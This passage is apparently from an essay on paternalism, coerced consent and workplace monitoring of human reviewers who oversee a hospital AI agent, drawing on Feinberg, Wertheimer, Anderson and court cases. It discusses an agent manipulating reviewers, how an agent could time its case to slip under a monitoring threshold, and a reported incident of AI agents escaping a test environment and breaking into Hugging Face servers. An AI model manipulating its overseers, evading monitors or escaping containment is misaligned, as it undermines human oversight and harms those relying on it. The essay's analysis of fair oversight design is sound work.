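Suppose Tolland tells her manager that the ban on outside transfers is too strict. Because the agent has made the same complaint, the manager concludes that it has influenced her and ignores her objection. If she had praised the ban, he would have taken that as support for it. On this reasoning, no reviewer could show him that a safeguard is a mistake.

Feinberg warned against the same circular reasoning in judgements about mental illness, where someone argues that a choice is so strange that it must be a symptom of illness, and then that the illness makes the choice involuntary. He insisted on evidence of illness besides the choice itself.

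An objection can still be some evidence of manipulation, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. If *M* means that the agent has manipulated a reviewer and *D* means that she disagrees with the safeguard, then:

$$P(M \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(D \mid M)\,P(M) + P(D \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent has manipulated 10% of reviewers and that 80% of those object to the ban. If only 5% of the other reviewers object, the agent has manipulated 64% of the objectors. If the ban is badly designed and 40% of the others object, it has manipulated only 18% of the objectors.

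The manager therefore can't interpret Tolland's objection without estimating how many clear-headed reviewers would object. That estimate depends on how good the ban is, which is the point in dispute. If he assumes that no clear-headed reviewer would object, the formula gives a probability of 100%, but only because he assumed the answer.

Feinberg also defended the right to disagree with experts. He imagined a distinguished biochemist who wants to take a drug that government laboratories consider harmful, though his own experiments suggest it does good. Feinberg thought that as long as nobody knows for certain, the biochemist may act on his own view and risk being wrong. It is equally uncertain whether a ban on outside transfers does more good than harm, so Tolland should be free to criticise it and her manager should answer her criticism. But she has no right to act on her opinion as the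 biochemist may, because he would take the drug himself and she would be testing her opinion on patients.

### Two ways out of the circle

An employer can avoid treating dissent as a symptom by opening an inquiry only after events unrelated to a reviewer's opinion of the rules. Such events might include spending more than 90 minutes discussing one request with the agent, approving a request within an hour of refusing it, or citing a log entry that does not exist. Tolland could then call the ban idiotic at every staff meeting without consequences, while a colleague who admires the ban would face an inquiry if she talked to the agent about one request for two hours.

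An agent that learned about the 90-minute limit could finish its case in 89 minutes, so the company should tell reviewers what kinds of event count as triggers but keep the exact thresholds secret. Careful reviewers may ask more questions and reach the limits more often, so a trigger should at first lead only to a conversation.

A manager could also choose triggers that seem neutral but mostly catch his critics. If he knows that the ban's opponents work the night shift, he might pick "approvals after 10 p.m." The company can check for this by comparing how often the triggers catch opponents and supporters of its rules. A large difference would need an explanation, but the manager might not be at fault. An agent that wanted the ban lifted would turn the people it influenced into opponents, so triggers that detected its influence could also catch more opponents.

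A trigger only determines when the company looks. To judge what happened, the company needs someone who has had no contact with the model. If that person studies the logs, talks to the hospital's engineers and agrees with Tolland, the model's persuasiveness is unlikely to explain the agreement. An overseer who is right can then show it, which was impossible under the manager's reasoning.

The outside reviewer could still hear the agent's case second-hand, because Tolland may repeat its arguments as her own. Many of the analysts did this in Anthropic's experiment. The reviewer should therefore form a view from the logs before speaking to her. Those logs should come from a source the agent cannot edit, because the reviewer, like Goldman's jurors, depends on whoever selects the evidence.

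Feinberg imagined a tribunal for people who had been stopped from harming themselves. It would investigate the facts itself instead of making them prove their sanity, and it would ask whether the choice was really theirs, not whether it was wise. A review of Tolland's approvals has to ask whether each decision was really hers and also whether it was right, because patients bear the consequences, but it should answer the two questions separately. If she understood a request perfectly and was still wrong to approve it, that would be a reason to reverse the approval and perhaps to train her, but it would not show that the agent had influenced her.

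If outside reviewers never sided with an overseer over several years, the company should suspect that the circular reasoning had returned in a more elaborate form.

### Critics of the distinction

Some philosophers doubt that we can rely this heavily on the line between soft and hard paternalism. Feinberg held that hard paternalism is unnecessary because soft paternalism can justify every reasonable restriction. Pope (2005), in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?*, replies that this seems to work only because Feinberg stretched the soft category to include restrictions that are actually hard paternalism. Pope wants people who rely on hard paternalism to admit it, so that others can criticise their reasons.

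Tolland's employer faces the same temptation, because "she is too attached to the agent to think straight" sounds gentler than "she knows what she is doing, and we think it is bad for her". But if the second is the real reason, giving the first insults her and makes the decision harder to challenge.

Feinberg later softened his own position, according to Pope (2003), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*. In *Harm to Self*, he held that a person's own good could never outweigh the right to choose. In the last volume of the same series, he conceded that it always counts for something, though rarely enough to justify interference. Pope argues that hard paternalism is justified if and only if a restriction meets seven conditions:

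1. There is strong evidence that it meets the other six.
2. It aims to protect the person from significant harm.
3. The person has little interest in making this choice freely, or has a strong but irrational interest in it.
4. No morally better and less restrictive method, such as soft paternalism, is available.
5. It is very likely to work.
6. It prevents more harm than it causes.
7. It restricts the person no more than necessary.

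A ban on Tolland's late chats would fail the first two conditions, since nobody has strong evidence that the chats harm her significantly. Moving her off the suicidal conversations might meet them if a doctor found that her health was failing and shorter shifts had not helped. The third condition would be harder to meet, because if she considers this the most worthwhile work she has ever done, she has a strong interest in choosing it, and the employer would have to call that interest irrational. Unless the employer had independent evidence, it would be judging her state of mind by her disagreement with it.

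The philosopher Jason Hanna rejects the distinction altogether in his 2018 book *In Our Best Interest*. According to Cohen's review, Hanna argues that advancing people's interests is always a valid reason to interfere with them. He thinks interference is permissible when it serves the person's best interest overall and wrongs nobody else.

Feinberg opposed laws that force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but would have allowed a law that made them take a safety course before deciding for themselves. Hanna asks what justifies forcing the course on a rider who does not want it. If the reason is that it is good for her, paternalism is acceptable after all. If that reason is not good enough, the course is as wrong as the helmet law, because it takes away her freedom to decide the conditions under which she chooses. The same dilemma applies if Tolland's employer makes her attend a briefing on emotional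 attachment to AI before letting her decide about the late chats.

A soft paternalist could say that the briefing is a small interference worth making, but this abandons the claim that a person's own good never justifies overriding a voluntary choice. Arneson would welcome the concession. He calls an absolute ban on paternalism fanaticism, because the good at stake can be enormous and the interference slight. He also points out that, on Feinberg's account, the common excuse that Tolland will be grateful in ten years doesn't make an employer's interference soft, because softness depends on the quality of her choice now.

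Cohen defends the opponents of paternalism. A reasonable person may want to make her own decisions and bear the consequences, even if she would do better under someone else's guidance. Some smokers might prefer a world in which they are free to smoke and suffer for it. Cohen thinks such a person can reasonably say that her welfare gives other people no reason to interfere without her consent.

Hanna's view would have an unexpected advantage for overseers. An employer that could say "this is bad for you" would not need to declare anyone manipulated, so it would have less reason to treat dissent as a sign of manipulation. But the employer would then decide what was good for Tolland while profiting from quick approvals and compliant staff. Hanna treats the worry that states will abuse such power as separate from whether a person's interests can justify interference. Cohen illustrates the point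 with drug laws that disadvantage people of colour, which would be a reason to object to the discriminatory design and application of those laws, not to paternalism. Even if Hanna is right to separate the two questions, Tolland has good reason to care who holds this power over her.

### Workers who accept the risk

American courts have had to decide whether an employer may turn workers away for their own safety. Mario Echazabal began working for contractors at a Chevron oil refinery in 1972 and twice applied for a job with Chevron itself. Each time, the company offered him the job if he passed a medical examination, then withdrew the offer because the examination showed a liver problem. The cause turned out to be hepatitis C, and Chevron's doctors said chemicals at the refinery would make it worse. At Chevron's request, the contractor removed him from the refinery and laid him off in 1996.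 Two medical witnesses disputed that the work would harm him, and he was willing to take the risk.

He sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which lets employers reject people whose disability poses a direct threat to *others* in the workplace. The Act does not mention threats to the workers themselves, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, issued a regulation extending this defence to cover them. The National Council on Disability's *Brief Amicus Curiae of NCD in Support of Respondents* (2002) argued that Congress never intended this and that disabled people have a right to decide for themselves.

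In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Echazabal* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the regulation. Justice David Souter accepted that Congress had wanted to stop workplace paternalism, but he thought Congress was targeting "sham protection", in which employers excluded whole groups of disabled people because of stereotypes while claiming to act for their good. The regulation instead required an individual assessment, based on current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence, of how likely the work was to harm the individual worker, how soon, and how seriously. The Court left the lower court to consider whether Chevron's examination had met that standard.

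The rule is hard paternalism to the extent that it protects people who know the risk and accept it. Chevron had other motives, including the cost of sick leave and the fear of lawsuits. The requirement of an individual assessment is still a useful guide for Tolland's employer. It should find out how she is, rather than move her because people who live alone tend to become attached to AI systems or because most reviewers find suicidal conversations upsetting.

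The second half of Souter's opinion relied on *Chevron* deference, which required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of a vague law. The doctrine was named after a 1984 case involving the same company. The Supreme Court abolished it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024, as ASAN's *The End of Chevron Deference and the Disability Community* (2024) explains. But according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the Court said it was not overruling earlier decisions that had upheld regulations on that basis. *Echazabal* therefore remains good law, and no court appears to have reconsidered it.

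The EEOC regulation upheld in *Echazabal* is more open to challenge than it was. In July 2025 a federal court in New York struck down a different EEOC regulation, which let some workers sue early, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court Rules EEOC Early Right to Sue Regulation* (2025). The judge noted that the older cases supporting that regulation had relied on *Chevron* deference, the National Law Review reports. However, the Supreme Court had never ruled on that regulation, whereas it had upheld the one in *Echazabal*. Robertson, in *Key Disability Rights Regulations Will Remain Authoritative*, argues that a core of long-standing disability regulations should survive the end of *Chevron* deference. If the Supreme Court did reopen the question, the first half of Souter's opinion might not save the regulation, because he found there only that the Act does not forbid the regulation,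 not that the regulation is the best reading of the Act.

In an earlier case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court distinguished the risk to a worker from the risk to other people. Alabama barred women from guard jobs that involved close contact with inmates in its maximum-security prisons for men. The Court said a woman should normally decide for herself whether a job is too dangerous, but it upheld the ban, reasoning that in these violent and understaffed prisons an attack on a female guard would also endanger inmates and other staff.

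By the same reasoning, Tolland may decide for herself about lost sleep and late chats as long as they affect only her, and her employer may step in once they affect her reviews. But *Dothard* also shows how easily an employer can present a worker's own risk as a risk to others. Alabama relied on a generalisation about women, and nobody had to show that Dianne Rawlinson, who wanted the job, would have been a worse guard. In *Echazabal*, the Court distinguished cases about judgements on a whole sex from a rule that requires individual assessment.

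Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented from the part of *Dothard* that upheld the ban. He argued that the right response to attacks on guards was to punish the inmates who committed them, not to keep women out of the job. Similarly, Tolland's employer controls the agent, so before restricting her, it could stop the agent from encouraging her to confide after hours.

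## When workplace conditions undermine consent

Chevron would not let Mario Echazabal take a risk he wanted to take. More often, workers accept terms they would refuse if they could afford to. Coerced consent is not valid, so an employer that cites a worker's signature to justify its safeguards has to consider whether the worker could have said no.

Suppose Ruth Tolland has a colleague, Marta Ilic, who does the same reviews through a staffing agency. Tolland is well paid and has offers from two other companies. Ilic supports her parents, and if she loses the job, she has 60 days to find another visa sponsor. On Monday the company announces that it will read everything reviewers write to the agent. Reviewers must sign the new policy by Friday or leave, and both women sign.

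### Threats and offers

The modern debate about coercion began with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick holds that one person coerces another when the first credibly announces that a choice will have unwelcome consequences and the second avoids that choice partly to escape them. Ilic's case seems to fit this definition, but so does almost any bargain. A travel agent also announces that a customer who doesn't pay will get no holiday. A robber could say "Your money or your life", but so could a company selling the only cure for a disease.

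A threat is usually distinguished from an offer by whether refusing it would leave the person worse off than a baseline, the situation they would otherwise be in. The robber makes a threat because the victim would otherwise have kept both their money and their life. The patient receives an offer because they would have died without the drug anyway.

The baseline could be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen, and Nozick showed that these can differ. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does as he is told. The promise is an offer compared with an ordinary morning but a threat compared with how anyone ought to be treated, and most people would say that it coerces the slave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

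What normally happens is also a poor baseline for telling threats from offers in employment. Ilic has always worked without this monitoring, so by that baseline the new policy counts as a threat to her. But the same terms would count as an offer to someone who applied for her job a week later. It would be odd if the company could turn a threat into an offer just by replacing its staff.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) sets two tests for whether a proposal is coercive, the first of which uses a moral baseline. First, the proposal must threaten to make the person worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in, since a wrongful threat can be too trivial to compel anyone. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates the first test with an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you". On views like Wertheimer's, that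 proposal is coercive, but telling an employee to do her job or be fired is not, although the penalty is the same.

Suppose the company has a right to read chats with the agent as a condition of reviewing, but no right to search reviewers' personal phones. Wertheimer's tests then give these results:

| Condition of keeping the job | Tolland, with two other offers | Ilic, with 60 days to find a sponsor |
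|---|---|---|
| The company reads her chats with the agent | Not coerced | Not coerced, although she has no reasonable alternative |
| The company may search her personal phone | Wrongly threatened, but able to refuse | Coerced, so her consent is invalid |

Joel Feinberg's account gives less weight to rights. He asks how much pressure a proposal puts on a person's will and how bad she considers the alternatives, so he could count Ilic as coerced in both rows. But on his account, the threat of a pat on the back can also coerce someone who is terrified of being patted. Kiener adds that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they need a further value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent.

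Under Wertheimer's tests, whether Ilic's signature counts as consent depends on whether the company was entitled to make signing a condition of keeping her job, and the signature cannot settle that. The company, like any employer that relies on signatures, therefore has to justify the monitoring on other grounds before it can appeal to consent. Tolland's signature is at least some evidence that a person with alternatives finds the terms tolerable, while Ilic's shows only that she prefers them to losing her job.

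### Few options and unfair terms

Consent can be valid even when a person has few options. A patient who will die without an operation can validly agree to it, even though she has no reasonable alternative. According to Kiener, almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group to do the coercing, and Ilic's employer did not write the visa rules.

It would be different if the company itself had closed off her alternatives. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building boats, and he called the offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion may lie in stopping the boats rather than in the offer. Either way, the employer cannot treat the islander's acceptance as free. An AI company that bound its reviewers with broad non-compete clauses, or asked its rivals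 not to hire them, would be doing something similar.

A company that leaves the boats alone may still exploit someone, that is, take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if the seller had walked past, but worse off than she would have been at a fair price. So a person can agree to a deal, benefit from it and still be exploited.

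Monitoring terms can be exploitative in the same way as prices. Because Tolland has other offers, she might be able to insist that only the safety team reads her chats and that the company deletes them after 90 days. If the company denies Ilic those protections simply because she cannot leave, it profits unfairly from her weak position, even if it is entitled to some monitoring.

*Exploitation's grounding problem* argues that people in many standard cases of exploitation give valid consent, and that if valid consent changes what is permissible, many of those cases are not wrong. The company could use this argument, since it had no duty to hire Ilic, she prefers the job to unemployment, and nobody deceived her. Someone who accepts the argument about her pay should still worry about her reviews, because the patients have not agreed to anything.

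Ditz and colleagues treat self-control as a condition of effective oversight, and they count being threatened by another person as a loss of it. They also note that poor working conditions can erode motivation and attention. If Ilic's manager orders her to approve a doubtful transfer, the 60-day limit on her visa gives her the same reason to obey that it gave her to sign the policy. An overseer who can't risk refusing her employer's terms will also find it hard to refuse when the employer wants a transfer released.

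### Employers as private governments

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most American workers live under private government without noticing it. She says a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when those who must obey have no say in how it runs and cannot hold it to account. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason or none, with exceptions such as racial discrimination. In many states they can therefore punish someone for her politics, her friends or what she posts online at the weekend.

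Anderson accepts that a firm needs managers who can assign work, but she argues that this need does not justify giving them power over employees' private lives. Her complaint applies directly to limits on off-duty use of a model. It also applies to the monitoring of chats if managers can change the rules at will and reviewers cannot appeal.

One reply is that competition limits employers' power because workers can leave. A company with intrusive rules has to pay more or lose staff to a company with better ones. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response published in the same book, adds that employers often restrict workers to protect other workers, as when they dismiss someone for abusive remarks. Anderson objects that the argument that workers can leave would also imply that Mussolini was not a dictator, since Italians could emigrate.

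Both sides are partly right about overseers. Tolland's two job offers probably protect her better than a complaints procedure would, and a company that badly needs her skills has a reason to listen to her. But those offers do nothing for Ilic. Even Tolland is protected only while other employers have different rules. Few companies build the most capable models, and if all of them limited what reviewers did at home, changing jobs would not free her from the limits. Competition is also bad at curbing practices that applicants cannot see, such as a manager searching the chat logs for complaints about himself.

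Anderson would give workers a say in how the firm is run as well as the ability to leave it. She points to Germany, where employees of larger companies elect some of the board and can elect works councils. These councils also have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A council at Tolland's company could negotiate one monitoring policy for all reviewers, so Ilic would benefit from the bargaining power of colleagues who can afford to leave. Agency workers would need an explicit right to be included, since the company might otherwise treat them as someone else's staff.

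### Refusing to enforce harsh terms

Suppose a court refused to enforce a clause that let the company search Ilic's phone. A defender of freedom of contract might call the refusal paternalistic, because it overrides a bargain an adult chose to make. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin answers this objection in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000).

Unconscionability is the legal doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. In the famous case *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on credit from a shop in Washington for several years. Under the contract, she still owed something on every item until she had paid for all of them. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the shop tried to take back her earlier purchases too. A federal appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce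 unconscionable terms, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether these terms were unconscionable.

Shiffrin argues that a judge can refuse without trying to protect Williams from her own choices. The judge may object to helping the shop treat her that way. Similarly, a person can decline to help a friend collect a debt on cruel terms without having any opinion on whether the debtor was wise to borrow.

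Ilic gets less protection from this argument than Williams does, because an employer can usually dismiss a worker without going to court, whereas the shop needed a court's help to recover its goods. If a judge only declines to enforce the phone clause, the company can still fire her for refusing the search. Preventing that would require a law on dismissal or privacy, which interferes with the company more directly. The purpose of such a law could still be to stop employers from exploiting people who have no good alternative, rather than to protect Ilic from her own decisions.

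Shiffrin also defines paternalism more broadly than Dworkin. On her account, someone can act paternalistically by taking over a decision that properly belongs to another person because they trust their own judgement more, even if they are not acting for that person's good. Banning Tolland from using the model at home could be paternalistic even though the ban is meant to protect patients, because what she reads in the evening is hers to decide. Requiring a second approver would not be paternalistic, because the power to approve transfers never belonged to her in the same way.

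### Why European regulators doubt employees' consent

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis to use anyone's personal data. Consent is one such basis, but people must give it freely and be able to withdraw it without negative consequences. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded that employees can almost never do this because they depend on their employer. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, took the same view in its 2020 guidelines on consent. An employee may reasonably fear that refusing will count against her, even if her employer does not intend it to.

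The guidelines allow exceptions. If a film crew wants to record in part of an office, the employer can ask staff there for consent, provided that anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Those staff can refuse without being worse off, which neither Tolland nor Ilic could do with the chat policy.

Their employer would therefore usually need a different legal basis:

- *Legal obligation* applies when a law requires the employer to use the data. A duty to keep an AI system's logs could cover those logs, but not a search of private messages.
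- *Performance of a contract* covers data the employer needs in order to carry out the employment contract, such as bank details for paying wages. Putting a monitoring clause in the contract does not make the monitoring necessary.
- *Legitimate interests* is the most likely basis for reading chats with the agent. The employer must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the employee's interests and rights do not outweigh it. She also has a right to object.

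A public body carrying out its official tasks cannot rely on legitimate interests and needs a basis in law for those tasks. National employment law may add conditions, and messages that reveal a reviewer's health need extra justification.

The legitimate-interests test has a large advantage over signed consent because it does not depend on how badly someone needs the job. An employer has to explain to both Tolland and Ilic why it needs to read their chats and why a less intrusive measure would not work.

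An employee who knows that personal messages are banned at work may not know that the employer reads them, and may still have a privacy claim if it does. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a Romanian company had dismissed an engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, for sending personal messages from an account he had opened for work. It had recorded the messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée. He knew that the company banned personal use of its equipment, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. They had not properly considered whether the company had told him in advance that it might read his messages, why it needed to read them, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

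### What happened to content moderators

Content moderators are the closest documented case of workers who agree to face a known danger to protect other people. They look at violent and abusive posts so that a platform's users do not have to. Tolland's second assignment, reading conversations between suicidal patients and a chatbot, is almost the same work. But the main danger to moderators is trauma, rather than being persuaded by the material to approve something harmful.

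In January 2020, The Verge reported that the contractor Accenture had asked people moderating YouTube videos in Texas to sign a form warning that the work could affect their mental health and even lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Accenture said that signing was voluntary, but workers told The Verge that they risked losing their jobs if they refused.

A warning like this is better than none, and anyone deciding whether to take the job should have it. But a moderator who acknowledges that she might develop PTSD has not agreed that her employer may skimp on breaks or counselling. Someone who already has the job may also be unable to act on the warning because she has no other job to go to.

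Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a case covering 11,250 current and former moderators in four American states. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis would receive more. YouTube settled a smaller case for $4.3 million in 2022. The settlements indicate that the companies thought the claims serious enough to pay for, though they do not establish who was right, and Facebook admitted no wrongdoing.

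The litigation in Kenya has also been about who counts as the employer. Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for a contractor called Sama, which dismissed him in 2019 after he tried to organise his colleagues. He sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. The following year more than 180 moderators brought a case over mass redundancies. Many had come from other African countries and stood to lose their right to stay in Kenya along with their jobs, so their position was much like Ilic's.

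Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, since it was a foreign company and had not employed the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could proceed there, but did not decide whether Meta was liable. In December, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 moderators with PTSD. They were already suing and had volunteered for assessment, so the figure does not show how common PTSD is among moderators generally. In April 2025, The Guardian reported that lawyers were preparing similar claims for moderators in Ghana. The same month, moderators' unions from several countries launched a global alliance in Nairobi.

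Most AI overseers will see nothing as disturbing as a moderator does, but more ordinary frustrations can still make their work hard to bear. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clear responsibilities, a meaningful part in the task and contact with other overseers. An employer that offers none of these will struggle to keep people who have alternatives, and could end up relying on people like Ilic.

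### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In July, the company had revealed that its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside nonprofit that investigated the incident.

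In a public statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what they had disclosed. The company said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which it said it encourages, and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

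The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, where they say they believe they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. The company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak posted that he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

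According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice. Greenblatt denied being the source of the leak, and all three denied sharing confidential information outside the company.

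Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove this access, which it had given her for recruiting. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The letter also said that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, the executives answered that testing needed to go quickly to keep the release on schedule.

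The public evidence does not establish which account of the dismissals is right. OpenAI may know of a serious breach that it cannot describe without revealing secrets, it may have used its information rules against inconvenient people, or its motives may have been mixed. The rules were meant to protect company secrets, not to stop AI systems from influencing anyone. But an employer could also cite the need to protect oversight to justify reading messages, restricting contact with outsiders and removing people from their work.

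Such rules can silence people even when the employer is honest. Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Nobody has measured how widespread that fear is, but it would be reasonable for someone who did not know what the three had done wrong. A reviewer who cannot tell which conversations are forbidden will avoid some that are allowed, and probably more if she has a visa like Ilic's.

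Clear rules would help. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to its employees' and told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considers especially likely to leak. Whether or not that exception is too broad, an employee can know about it before she speaks. An employer accused of silencing a critic is also more believable if it can show that it punished employees who hadn't criticized it for the same breach.

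The request to unlock personal phones raises the same question as Ilic's signature. Whether people freely agree to such a search depends on what they expect to happen if they refuse. If an employee expects to lose her job for refusing, handing over her phone is not good evidence that she consents.

### When consent fails but the danger remains

The company could accept all this and reply that the danger to patients justifies its safeguards whether or not Ilic signed freely. This reply is partly right, since invalid consent does not by itself make a safeguard wrong.

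But Ilic then keeps her claim to privacy, and even a company that is justified in overriding it still owes her something. Feinberg's example is a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is justified, but he should still pay the owner for the damage. He should also use any firewood in the cabin before burning the furniture.

Ilic's pay partly reflects how few choices she has, so it is weak evidence that the company has compensated her fairly for the burden. The company could more plausibly say that wages cover the burden for Tolland, who could have held out for more. A fixed supplement for anyone under intensive monitoring, at the same rate for employees and agency staff, would keep compensation from depending on bargaining power.

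Danger to patients also does not explain why the burden of reducing it should fall on Ilic. If the company reads all her messages because that is cheaper than hiring an independent second reviewer, it is sacrificing her privacy to save money and cannot honestly call the intrusion necessary. It would be a warning sign if the company searched contractors but exempted permanent staff with the same power to approve.

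There is a limit to what can reasonably be asked of the company. If treating reviewers fairly made human review too expensive, the company might replace them with another AI system, and the patients might be worse off. But cost alone should not excuse the company, because it can include the cost of safe oversight in the price it charges hospitals for the agent, as it would the cost of secure servers.

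### Conditions for fair safeguards

An employer can make its safeguards much easier to justify by adopting terms that would be fair even to someone who could not refuse them. The first such term is *notice*. Reviewers should know in advance what the company reads, who sees it, and which conversations with outsiders it forbids. Bărbulescu's case suggests that a general ban on personal messages does not replace telling people that someone may read their messages.

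*Limits on use* matter because records can be useful for more than their original purpose. If a company collects chats to detect the agent's influence, managers should not be able to use them to trace a critic or find out who is starting a union. The difficult case is a chat that happens to show a reviewer selling patient records. The company should not ignore it, but an exception for "serious misconduct" could be read so broadly that the limits would mean little. A narrow list of crimes and immediate dangers would be safer, with someone outside the reviewer's management deciding whether an item on the list applies. Routine monitoring should not include personal phones.

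If the company wants to remove Ilic permanently, she needs an *appeal*. The company has to begin by giving her written reasons specific enough to answer, and "breach of trust" is too vague. Some evidence may be too sensitive to publish, but the company can show it to her or to a representative who has agreed to keep it secret. If it suspends her as a precaution, it should pay her until the appeal is over.

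A *safe exit* would do the most to repair her consent. If reviewers who reject a new safeguard could move to other work on the same pay, refusing would be much more like declining to appear in the film crew's recording. Where no other work exists, the company could offer several months' pay and continue to sponsor Ilic's visa for as long as the law allows. The company would have to write this into its contract with the staffing agency, or each could say she was the other's responsibility. Tolland and Ilic would then both have a reasonable alternative, so a signature from either would count for more as consent.

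These terms offer little protection if the manager who benefits from breaking them also decides whether he has broken them, so the last condition is *independent review*. Ditz and colleagues' model of human oversight includes an external advisory board that gives overseers guidelines, separately from the superiors who give them instructions. Such a board could also hear appeals and inspect how the company uses its monitoring records. Reviewers, including agency staff, should choose some of its members and remain free to go to a public authority instead. The board would also need the power to order reinstatement and back pay, because advice alone would not help Ilic once her 60 days had run out.
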